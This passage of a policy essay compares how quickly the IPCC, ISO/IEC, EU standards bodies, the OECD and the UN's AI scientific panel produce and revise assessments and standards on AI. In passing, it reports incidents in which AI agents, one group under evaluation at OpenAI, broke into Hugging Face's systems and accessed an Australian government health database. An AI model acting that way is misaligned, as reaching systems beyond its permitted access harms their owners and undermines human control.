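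The capacity argument is weaker because small island states and many least developed countries, which have even less capacity than the countries blocking a decision, did not raise the same worries about reviewing. Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the Lima talks for the Quaker UN Office, found "serious and genuine concerns" among the blocking countries, including about fairness in climate modelling. But she suspected that governments used some of the practical objections to hide reasons they would not give in public. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, sees both obstruction and legitimate points about inclusion. That seems right, though the two are hard to separate because a government can hold a sincere concern and also find it convenient.

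Poor countries lose influence when the process goes badly, whatever the timetable. The Hangzhou session overran by more than 30 hours, and many small delegations had to leave before the final decisions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*. Meeting online does not easily solve this. Before the December session, more than 30 African countries warned of unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten managed to take part. An AI assessment that moved its meetings online to save time would probably have the same problem.

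More funding could reduce the need for extra time. The IPCC's trust fund pays for experts from developing countries to take part, and a larger fund could pay for more help with reviews. But in the first half of 2025 the fund received 1.2 million Swiss francs and spent 2.9 million. The United States, which has historically provided 30% of direct contributions, had given nothing that year.

### Caution, and what approval buys

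Critics often complain that consensus produces timid findings. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues made the best-known case for this in their 2013 paper *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* They argued that the IPCC had under-predicted some important effects of warming in its physical-science reports, and had over-predicted less often. The usual example is the IPCC's 2007 projections of sea-level rise. Their upper figure of 59 centimetres by the end of the century excluded any future acceleration of ice flow, which the models of the time could not estimate. The IPCC stated this omission in the report, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the figure for a worst case.

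For temperature, by contrast, *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, 2020) found no consistent tendency to predict too little or too much warming in 17 projections made between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the observations, and 14 did after correction for differences between assumed and actual greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. These were model projections rather than negotiated texts, so they don't test the approval process directly, but they are evidence against a general bias towards caution in climate science. Excessive caution seems to be a bigger problem where scientists understand the mechanism poorly, as they did with ice sheets. If so, assessments of AI are also at risk, because AI is poorly understood too.

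Brysse and colleagues also blamed scientists' own habits of restraint and moderation rather than government interference. A panel of independent experts would share those habits, so removing the government veto would not necessarily make an AI assessment bolder.

Governments do try to soften the text. During the approval of the sixth synthesis report in March 2023, Saudi Arabia resisted a Finnish proposal to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Norway weakened language on cutting emissions. China tried to remove a central finding about how far emissions must fall, but accepted the same numbers in a chart. Quartz reported these exchanges and noted that the meeting overran by two days. Yet the summary opens with the statement that human activities have "unequivocally caused global warming", as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) records.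 All the governments that had argued over the wording agreed to that sentence. The IPCC also publishes the drafts and review comments after a report is final, so readers can check much of what changed.

These arguments produce a text that governments cannot easily disown, because it is awkward for a delegation to reject a finding that its own government approved. Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors could push back in the first stocktake when countries disputed how far the world was from its goals. Governments can still withhold their endorsement. In December 2018, two months after the panel approved the 1.5°C report, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate summit "welcome" it, though they did not produce a rival account of the science. Governments also use much material that nobody approved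 line by line, such as the UN Environment Programme's annual reports on the gap between pledges and goals.

Whether approval is worth the time depends on how often a body reports. In the IPCC's sixth cycle, the last round of government review and line-by-line approval took about three months for Working Group I's report, which hardly matters in a cycle of more than seven years. Adding three months to a yearly AI report with a three-month production lag would raise the average age of its evidence from nine months to twelve. At the faster of METR's two growth rates, on an average day capabilities would then be ten times as great as the report described, instead of just under six times.

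## How long ISO and IEC take to write a standard

ISO's rules allow 18, 24 or 36 months to develop an international standard. Even the longest of these limits is less than half the length of the last IPCC cycle. ISO and IEC also have a weaker test of consensus than the IPCC. Yet in 2026 the European Union postponed part of its AI law, partly because the technical standards meant to support it were late.

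### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC set out their procedure for writing standards in a shared rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, the rules exist to safeguard six principles that the World Trade Organization set for international standards, including transparency, openness and consensus. Governments that base their technical rules on international standards are better protected against complaints that those rules obstruct trade, so how the standards are made matters for trade.

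National bodies that want a say in a committee's work join it as participating members and must vote on its drafts.

| Stage | Who decides | Test | Usual period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members | Two-thirds of votes, and five members must offer experts (four in small committees) | 12 weeks |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group | Agreement within the group | None fixed |
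| Committee draft | Participating members | Consensus, with a two-thirds vote in case of doubt | 8–16 weeks |
| Draft international standard | All national members | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Final draft | All national members | As above | 8 weeks |

ISO applies both tests at the draft stage and does not count abstentions. If all 31 participating members of a committee voted, a draft would need 21 of them in favour. If 40 countries voted in total, eleven votes against would defeat it. A committee that makes no technical changes after this vote can skip the final vote.

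The comment and voting periods after the proposal total 28 to 36 weeks, less than a quarter of a 36-month project. This is close to the IPCC's 29 weeks of formal review. Experts spend most of the remaining time drafting the standard and answering comments, usually alongside another job.

Members must review a published standard at least every five years and decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. If a standard took three years to write, the original proposal can be eight years old before members have to review the standard, and any revision takes more time.

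### Quicker products

Committees can publish sooner if they accept less agreement. They can use a technical specification when a subject is still changing or when members cannot yet agree on a full standard. Two-thirds of the committee's voting members can approve it without a vote of all national members, and it comes up for review after three years. A publicly available specification needs even less agreement. ISO/IEC's *ISO project development flowchart* (2012) shows it going straight from an accepted proposal to approval of the draft. It lasts three years, and members can extend it once and must then turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it.

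An international workshop agreement bypasses the committees. Anyone interested can attend the workshop, and the participants settle the text, sometimes within a year. National bodies do not vote on it, so its authority depends largely on who took part.

Under the fast-track procedure, a document that another organisation has already written goes directly to the vote on a draft international standard. This saves drafting time, but it requires a good existing document, and members who would have preferred a different approach have little chance to argue for one. An amendment changes part of a standard without reopening the rest, though it still has to pass the draft votes.

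### ISO/IEC 42001

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, explains how an organisation should manage its AI. The organisation has to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what it finds. Outside auditors can certify that it does so.

SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint committee, took up the AI management system standard in about 2020. The final draft came out on 22 September 2023, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), and the IEC's online catalogue dates the standard to 18 December. The work took somewhat over three years, about the length of ISO's longest development track.

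On METR's original measurements, GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, had a time horizon of about nine seconds, and GPT-4, the leading model for most of 2023, had one of about five minutes. The leading model's time horizon grew more than thirtyfold while the committee worked. By November 2026 models could finish tasks that take a person about a week, but the standard's text had not changed. The European edition that Slovenia's standards body published in May 2026, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), adopted the 2023 text. The first five-year review is due by the end of 2028.

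This growth did not make the standard wrong, because the standard contains no claims about what models can do. An organisation can use the same procedure to assess the risks of a nine-second model and a one-week model, although it needs much better tests for the one-week model.

### What SC 42 is working on

ISO and IEC created SC 42, their joint committee on AI, in 2017. In December 2020, ISO listed 6 published standards and 22 in development. By July 2026, the committee had 44 published and 48 in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. Much of its newer work is at an early stage. In ISO's own list from mid-2026, 23 of the 49 projects under way had not reached a committee draft.

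Five of the titles on that list mention generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, and all five were still in development. Two are amendments that would add generative AI to the committee's basic vocabulary and its framework for machine learning. Both of those standards came out in 2022, the year OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and members were still drafting the amendments more than three years later. Guidance on the risks of generative AI had reached a committee draft. Guidance on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, had only just entered the programme. SC 42 is writing both as technical specifications, which follow the lighter procedure, but has not yet published either.

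No title mentions frontier models, AI agents or dangerous capabilities. The closest is a draft framework for "characterizing AI system methods and capabilities", which appears to be a tool for describing systems. SC 42's general standards on risk management and data quality also apply to frontier developers, but they do not specify how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards.

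### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act gives standards a bigger legal role. It sets broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the European Commission approves such a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, firms that follow it are presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. The Commission says this shifts the burden to the authorities, who have to prove that a firm does not comply.

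On 22 May 2023 the Commission asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, and they had set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, two years earlier. The original deadline was April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The committee missed it, and that month CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would run into 2026. Even so, in June the Commission replaced the request and extended the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed.

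Consensus was only one reason for the delay. In slides shown to the Council of the EU, CEN and CENELEC also cited the novelty and technical complexity of the standards, and said that many of the experts had never drafted one. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, adds that the standards bodies had limited resources and that some of the Act's requirements had no international precedent. The Commission also made its first request more than a year before the Act was final, so the committee began work while legislators were still changing the rules.

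Existing international standards were less useful than one might expect. The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it cited "foundational differences" between the standard and the law, both in their concepts of risk and in the purposes of their management systems. By September 2024 JTC 21 had also declined to develop two of the key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). That decision gave the committee more freedom to fit the texts to EU law, but left it with more to write itself.

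In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all of the committee's drafts and found faults in their technical detail, structure and scope, and in how the standards fitted together. Such faults take time to fix, and a faster vote would not have removed them.

On 30 September that year, CEN and CENELEC's governing boards stopped registering new proposals unconnected with the Commission's request, even though they acknowledged that some met a market need, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). New subjects would have to wait until the committee had dealt with comments on the requested standards. Two weeks later the boards adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six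 most delayed drafts. If a draft passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. They aimed to have the standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026.

The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their concern was reasonable, because a comment that would have improved a standard now has to wait for the second edition, and by then firms may have built their compliance systems around the first. But the committee had already missed two deadlines, and the companies preparing for the law had no standard.

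By July 2026 CEN and CENELEC had published EN 18286, on quality management systems. On 19 October the Commission announced that the standard had been cited in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It was the first harmonised standard for the Act and arrived 41 months after the request. The rest, including standards on risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and data quality, were still in development on 21 October, when the Parliament's researchers updated their timeline.

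By then the EU had changed the law. The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) cites the delayed standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It also cites member states' delays in setting up authorities and systems for checking compliance. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to start.

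| High-risk AI systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission had first proposed that the duties start once standards or other support became available, and no later than these new dates. The trade association Leaseurope (2026) reported that the final text made the dates fixed. That gives companies more certainty, but the public will not get the protections sooner if the committee finishes early.

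The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" instead of waiting if standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. The legislators therefore gave up more than a year of binding protection although the Commission had not tried this quicker procedure. It might have struggled to write good specifications in that time, since it would have faced the same technical problems with fewer experts.

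### The Code of Practice

The EU used a different process for general-purpose AI models, the category that includes frontier models. Drafting of a Code of Practice began on 30 September 2024, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. The process took just over nine months, although it finished about ten weeks after the date set in the Act.

Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the drafts. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, was one of them. Nearly a thousand participants could comment, including developers, academics and civil society groups, but none had a vote or veto. The Commission and the member states then assessed whether the result was adequate.

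The safety chapter covers the most advanced models and names four risks that developers must examine: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must define risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. They must also reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year. Because each developer has to supply up-to-date measurements, the Code can stay in force as models improve.

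Procedure alone may not explain why the Code took nine months and the harmonised standards 41, because the tasks also differed. Only a handful of companies build the models that the Code's safety chapter covers, and several had already published safety frameworks that the drafters could borrow from. The harmonised standards have to work for thousands of products in many industries, and their tests have to be precise enough for an inspector to repeat.

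The Code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Companies can decline to sign it, as Meta did, and only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) takes up some of the work that the Code's drafters did not finish. It examines one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing severe risks, explains how to interpret four kinds of responsibility, and gives companies a detailed checklist. The Commission published it in October 2026, more than 15 months after the Code. Developers could work from the Code in the meantime, but makers of high-risk systems were still waiting for their text.

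### Do process standards age slowly?

Defenders of slow standards can reply that speed matters little for most of what ISO and IEC write. A process standard describes how an organisation should manage a risk, while a performance standard sets a result that a product must achieve, or a way to measure it. On this view, growth in capabilities cannot make a standard obsolete if its text mentions no capability.

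SC 42's record gives this some support. As of mid-2026, ISO had marked four of the committee's published documents for revision. One covers how to measure how well AI systems classify things, two cover the quality of AI systems and how to evaluate it, and one is a collection of use cases. The use cases seem to age fastest. ISO has withdrawn the 2021 edition, and SC 42 is already planning to replace the edition that followed. ISO/IEC 42001 and the committee's guidance on risk management were not marked for revision. Age does not explain the difference, because two of the four documents are newer than ISO/IEC 42001.

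The vocabulary and the machine-learning framework fit this argument less well. Neither sets a level of performance, but both needed amending once generative AI became widespread. SC 42 registered a second amendment to each before it published the first. Standards of this kind can remain current when existing systems become much more capable, but still go out of date when a new kind of system appears. A management standard could have the same problem if, for example, its procedures assumed that a person starts and supervises each task, and companies then gave most of that work to AI agents.

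A bigger weakness is that a durable standard may leave out what a regulator most needs. Under the checklist that the Commission uses to judge harmonised standards, a standard should contain reproducible tests and set requirements for a product's design and properties, not for a company's competence or resources. The Act does require some processes, and the first standard to get through covers one of them, which suggests that process standards may also be easier to agree. But a company can follow every required process and still sell a system that discriminates or fails. Finding that out requires testing the system against a stated requirement, and SC 42 keeps having to revise tests of that kind.

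The Code of Practice partly gets around this by including up-to-date capability tests in its process. This works only if good tests exist and the regulator can judge the results. The Code also leaves each developer to propose how much risk is acceptable. No ISO, IEC or harmonised European standard yet sets the point at which a model's ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon should delay its release.

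Regulators are learning about frontier AI in other ways. On 16 November 2026, the Commission's AI Office briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum on new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. An office with its own technical staff can update such a briefing for each meeting, but it must go through a further procedure to turn the briefing into a test that companies must pass.

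### Who can take part

A standards committee depends on people whose employers can spare them for years. Luxembourg, which is small but rich, has found 28 national delegates on AI, according to its data sheet. For countries with fewer resources, ISO runs "twinning" partnerships, in which two member bodies work together to build capacity.

Sources disagree about who sits on the European committee, JTC 21. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from academia and 9% from civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or academia. The counts may differ partly because a self-employed consultant could be classed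 as business in one and independent in the other. Outsiders cannot easily check, since the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about the work.

Even an accurate headcount would not show who has time to write drafts and attend every meeting. The Commission argues that industry has to play a central role, because companies have the technical knowledge and will use the standards. It also funds four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. Together they receive an average of about €4.2 million a year, which must cover standards on every subject, from toys to machinery. The consumer group has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, while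 the environmental coalition seems mostly to monitor the work.

The Commission's evaluation of the European system found that these groups' main difficulties included the length of the process and the cost of taking part. A slow procedure is therefore not necessarily inclusive, because each extra year of meetings takes a larger share of a trade union's budget than of a large technology company's. But shortcuts can also favour large companies. The small group that took over the six late drafts in 2025 was made up of already active experts, so it was open mainly to organisations that had been able to pay for years of meetings.

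## How the OECD and the United Nations revise what they have agreed

A consensus body can change a text quickly once its members agree on the change. On 16 October 2023 an OECD committee approved a new definition of "AI system", and the OECD's Council, on which every member country sits, adopted it 23 days later, on 8 November. The old definition had stood for almost four and a half years, and ChatGPT had been publicly available for the last eleven months of that time.

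### The OECD's Principles

The committee began work on the AI Principles in May 2018, when it decided to set up an expert group. More than 50 people from government, industry, universities, trade unions and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee approved a draft in March, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019, a year after the work began. The formal text, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), sets out five principles for everyone who develops or operates AI systems and gives governments five recommendations, on matters such as research funding and help for displaced workers.

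The OECD's 2019 definition of AI did not fit text generators very well. It covered systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for "human-defined objectives", and a chatbot's poem is not a prediction, recommendation or decision in the ordinary sense. In 2023 the OECD added "content" to the list of outputs, allowed objectives to be "explicit or implicit", and recognised that some systems keep changing after release.

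The OECD published an analysis of language models in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. The new definition followed seven months later, and on 3 May 2024, 17 months after ChatGPT, ministers revised the Principles. Under the revised text, there should be ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in an undesired way. The text also covers deliberate misuse and false information, and mentions environmental sustainability explicitly for the first time.

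A deadline, as well as generative AI, prompted the 2024 revision. In 2019 the Council had told the committee to report on the Principles within five years. The report (OECD, 2024) is dated 24 April 2024, nine days before ministers acted on it. The committee had sent delegates a questionnaire the previous December, so preparation took more than four months.

The revised text requires another report within five years, by May 2029, and at least one every ten years after that. Members can act sooner, as they did with the 2023 definition, but without a deadline someone has to persuade 38 governments that a change is worth the trouble. Secretary-General Mathias Cormann said in the OECD's announcement that the revised Principles would help policymakers "keep pace with technology", but a text that may go ten years between reviews can do that only in a very general way.

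The Principles seem to have lasted well so far, though the best evidence comes from the people who maintain them. The 2024 report called them "fit for purpose overall", based largely on what governments told the committee. It also found that they had been useful. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both adopted the updated definition, and Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on the Principles for their national strategies. But some governments said they struggled to turn high-level values into practical measures.

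AI agents are a harder test of the Principles than chatbots are. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes how, in the summer of 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Principles rightly call for people to be able to override a misbehaving system, but they do not explain how to make this possible, and they do not mention agents. On 24 September, the OECD published a paper on how companies and governments develop, use and govern agents.

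### The OECD's faster tools

The OECD also runs several tools that it can update without reopening the Principles. They vary a great deal in how current they are.

| Output | How it changes | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Principles | Members agree on a revision | Text of May 2024, next report due by May 2029 |
| Database of national AI policies | Governments report twice a year | Up to about six months behind, if governments reply |
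| Incidents monitor | The OECD gathers media reports continuously | Near real time, for incidents that reach the media |
| Capability indicators | Experts rate AI on nine scales | Ratings of November 2024 |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Developers choose to submit reports | As old as each developer's last report |

The incidents monitor is the fastest of these. The OECD built it on international media coverage because companies and governments do not disclose many incidents. Late disclosure still delays it. On 23 September 2026 Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The monitor could pick that up the same day, but not while only the people involved knew about it. The counts are also hard to interpret,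 because a rise may mean more incidents or more journalists writing about them. The latest trend analysis on OECD.AI, the organisation's AI website, dates from February 2026.

The OECD designed its capability indicators to track the frontier of AI. Each of the nine scales covers a human ability, such as language, problem solving or handling objects. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, and level 5 matches the full human ability. The OECD uses benchmark results where it has them and expert judgement elsewhere. More than 50 outside experts took part in the work over five years.

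According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, experts finalised the ratings in November 2024. The OECD published them seven months later, in June 2025. The ratings did not cover the first widely used "reasoning" models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, the team promised to rate those models in the next edition and to update the scales in early 2026.

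Early in 2026 the team was still looking for material, and the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* listed keeping the indicators up to date as one of two priorities for the year. In July the OECD's page for the indicators still described them as a beta version, with a full version to follow once the team had a systematic way of updating them. The published ratings are now 25 months old. Between March 2025 and November 2026 alone, the longest time horizon reported by METR grew roughly 40-fold.

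The problem-solving rating for language models now looks especially doubtful. In 2024 the experts put these models at level 1, below older systems that follow hand-written rules. The team also advised that current AI was unlikely to affect jobs that need level 4 abilities, such as operating in unknown environments. Since then, models have learned to play nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games without instructions. Playing a small game is different from working on a building site, so the advice may still be right for many jobs, but a reader in December 2026 can't tell from the indicators.

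The scales have aged much better than the ratings. The OECD chose human abilities as its yardstick partly because they change very little, and a five-level description of language or vision should stay usable until AI passes the top level. But the OECD has no quick way to update the ratings. The main obstacle seems to be deciding what each new benchmark result implies about a human ability, rather than diplomacy. For social skills or creativity, there may be no good benchmark.

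New work can also rely on old ratings. In May 2026 the OECD released *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which builds on the indicators and compares "current AI capabilities" with what different occupations require. In June 2026 the project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed no ratings newer than those of November 2024. If the measure uses those ratings, its information on current capabilities was already 18 months old when it was published.

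The last tool in the table supports a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 group of wealthy democracies agreed in 2023 through its Hiroshima process. Developers can submit reports on how they manage risks, in a common format that makes companies easier to compare. The updating is therefore done by the people who know most about the newest models. But reporting is voluntary, and a company that has just found an embarrassing problem has little reason to report it quickly.

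### From a promise to a panel

The United Nations had no AI text to revise, and spent most of its time creating the bodies that would do the work. In October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI. In September 2024, its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Member states accepted both ideas that month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) describes these early steps.

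| Step | Date | Months after the Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact | 22 September 2024 | 0 |
| Resolution 79/325 creates the panel and the Dialogue | 26 August 2025 | 11 |
| General Assembly appoints 40 members | February 2026 | 17 |
| Panel's first meeting | 3 March 2026 | 17 |
| Preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | 21 |
| First Global Dialogue | 6–7 July 2026 | 21 |
| First thematic brief | 21 September 2026 | 24 |
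| Second Dialogue, with the next annual report | 3–4 May 2027 | 31 |
| Review of the Compact | September 2027 | 36 |

The panel's first report came 21 months after governments promised to create the panel, and about 32 months after the advisory body began work. Of those 21 months, governments spent 11 negotiating a four-page resolution, the Secretary-General took nearly six to run an open call and choose 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, and the panel used only four.

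Most of this delay came from setting up the panel, so the next report should take only about ten months, from July 2026 to May 2027. The panel reported ten months after its founding, compared with 21 months for the IPCC, though it called its report preliminary and listed many gaps in the evidence. The delay could return in February 2029, when all 40 members' terms end at the same time. If choosing their successors takes as long as last time, the UN will have to start by August 2028 to avoid a gap.

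The Dialogue has moved more slowly than the panel, as one would expect of a meeting of 193 governments. It lasts at most two days a year. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel released its report on 1 July, so delegates had five days to read it before the first session in Geneva. IISD, a think tank that follows UN meetings, lists the four priorities Guterres set out there as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. In their September summary, the meeting's co-chairs noted that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

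The second round is more ambitious, because governments will try to find "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. The new co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, started on 16 October. They have to consult governments and reach these understandings in time for the Compact's review in September 2027. If they succeed, agreeing on priorities will have taken governments three years from the Compact.

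### What the resolution permits

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel one compulsory task, an annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel presents it at the Dialogue. The panel may also produce thematic briefs "as it deems necessary", which lets it respond to an event without asking any government first.

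The panel has already done so. Its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face break-in, came out about two months after the incident. A brief on helping countries build their own AI capacity was out by 20 November, when the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* listed it. The resolution refers to one annual report "including" thematic briefs, which, read strictly, could mean chapters of the report. The panel has taken the more useful reading and published them separately.

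This speed comes with less review. The panel released its first brief as an "advance unedited version" so that it would be ready when world leaders met in New York. Briefs in general receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, as Tony Oweke notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. A mistake in a brief could be hard to correct, since some leaders may read nothing else from the panel that year.

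The resolution also provides for the panel's co-chairs to update the General Assembly on its work and hear governments' views up to twice a year. There is no such limit on briefs, so the panel can publish as many as its members have time to write.

Other clauses restrict the panel more. It may only synthesise and analyse existing research, so it can't run its own tests of a new model, and the resolution gives it no right to information from developers. If a company holds the important evidence, the panel has to wait until somebody publishes it, however often the panel reports.

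Military uses of AI are outside the panel's mandate. This boundary is awkward because the same model can have civilian and military uses. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital, a criminal or an army, and the panel may examine only the first two uses. In September 2026 France brought the risks of frontier models to the UN Security Council, arguing that these models make expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. It was the Council's first meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The Council can discuss military matters, but it has no scientific panel on AI to advise it.

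The Assembly gave the panel no new money. The Secretary-General must support it "within existing resources", and the resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to donate, on condition that the UN makes the contributions public. The first report lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation set up by the founder of eBay, as donors. Donations are less secure than regular budget funding, so a panel that depends on them may struggle to promise a fixed number of briefs a year.

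Under the final paragraph of the resolution, the Assembly "may" consider during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue. The wording does not abolish the panel if governments fail to agree, but governments could change or end its mandate after only two annual reports, about 17 months before its members' terms end. The review is also the first good opportunity to fix problems, so the early date may help if the panel needs more staff or better access to evidence.

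### Independence without a plenary

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no equivalent of the IPCC's plenary, where all member governments meet to approve outlines and summaries. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and the panel says its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". It can report every year partly because governments do not argue over each sentence, as they do at the IPCC.

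Some governments wanted more influence over the panel. Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, recalls that the bloc asked for a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and have more say in nominating experts. Wealthier countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. This account comes from one side of the negotiation, though Oweke takes seriously the other side's worry that too much government involvement can damage a panel's scientific credibility. But complete isolation can make a panel's findings irrelevant to the people meant to use them.

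Governments also could not agree on detailed working rules, so, according to Oweke, they adopted a vague resolution to get the panel started. The plenaries of the IPCC and IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity, settled such rules themselves, including how to handle conflicts of interest and prepare reports. The UN panel has had to work out more of this for itself. The vague resolution probably saved months in 2025, and it has given the panel room to move quickly. But because governments never agreed on a procedure, any government unhappy with a finding can complain about how the panel reached it.

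Governments still influence the panel by voting on its members and deciding whether its mandate continues, but neither power lets them control the wording of a report. The panel faces a review after its second annual report, so it might hesitate to anger the countries whose votes it needs. However, its first brief does not seem timid, since it warned that halting the Hugging Face incident was no assurance of future control.

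Negotiators agreed more readily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. The resolution allows no more than two members to share a nationality or an employer, but it doesn't limit how many can come from the technology industry as a whole. Oweke found that four of the 40 members hold their main job at large US technology firms. Both of the panel's Americans are university professors, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, so those four must be citizens of other countries.

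Candidates must also disclose conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so. The resolution does not specify what happens after a disclosure, such as whether the member should leave the room. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported in September that the panel has close ties to donors who also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. The panel had published a brief on an OpenAI incident four days before the article, so readers had good reason to want a clear rule, even though a tie to a donor does not prove that anyone changed a finding.

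Governments were nearly as wary of the UN itself, whose agencies compete for money and mandates on AI. Oweke says governments wanted to limit the UN's role to administration and did not want to hand the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from two other UN agencies. The panel says the secretariat provides support on request and does not direct the scientific work.

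### The American objection

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to a Russian member.

The United States had asked for the recorded vote. Its representative, Lauren Lovelace, told the Assembly that the panel was a "significant overreach" and that the UN should not dictate AI governance, according to the Associated Press. Lovelace also complained that the UN had chosen the panel's members in a "nontransparent way", and said the United States would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

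Guterres argued that the panel would let all countries take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports what other governments said. Spain argued that AI creates an interdependence that no state can govern alone, and Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries and China, asked for fair inclusion in decisions about AI. The United Kingdom voted in favour but warned that the panel's legitimacy would depend on its independence and rigour.

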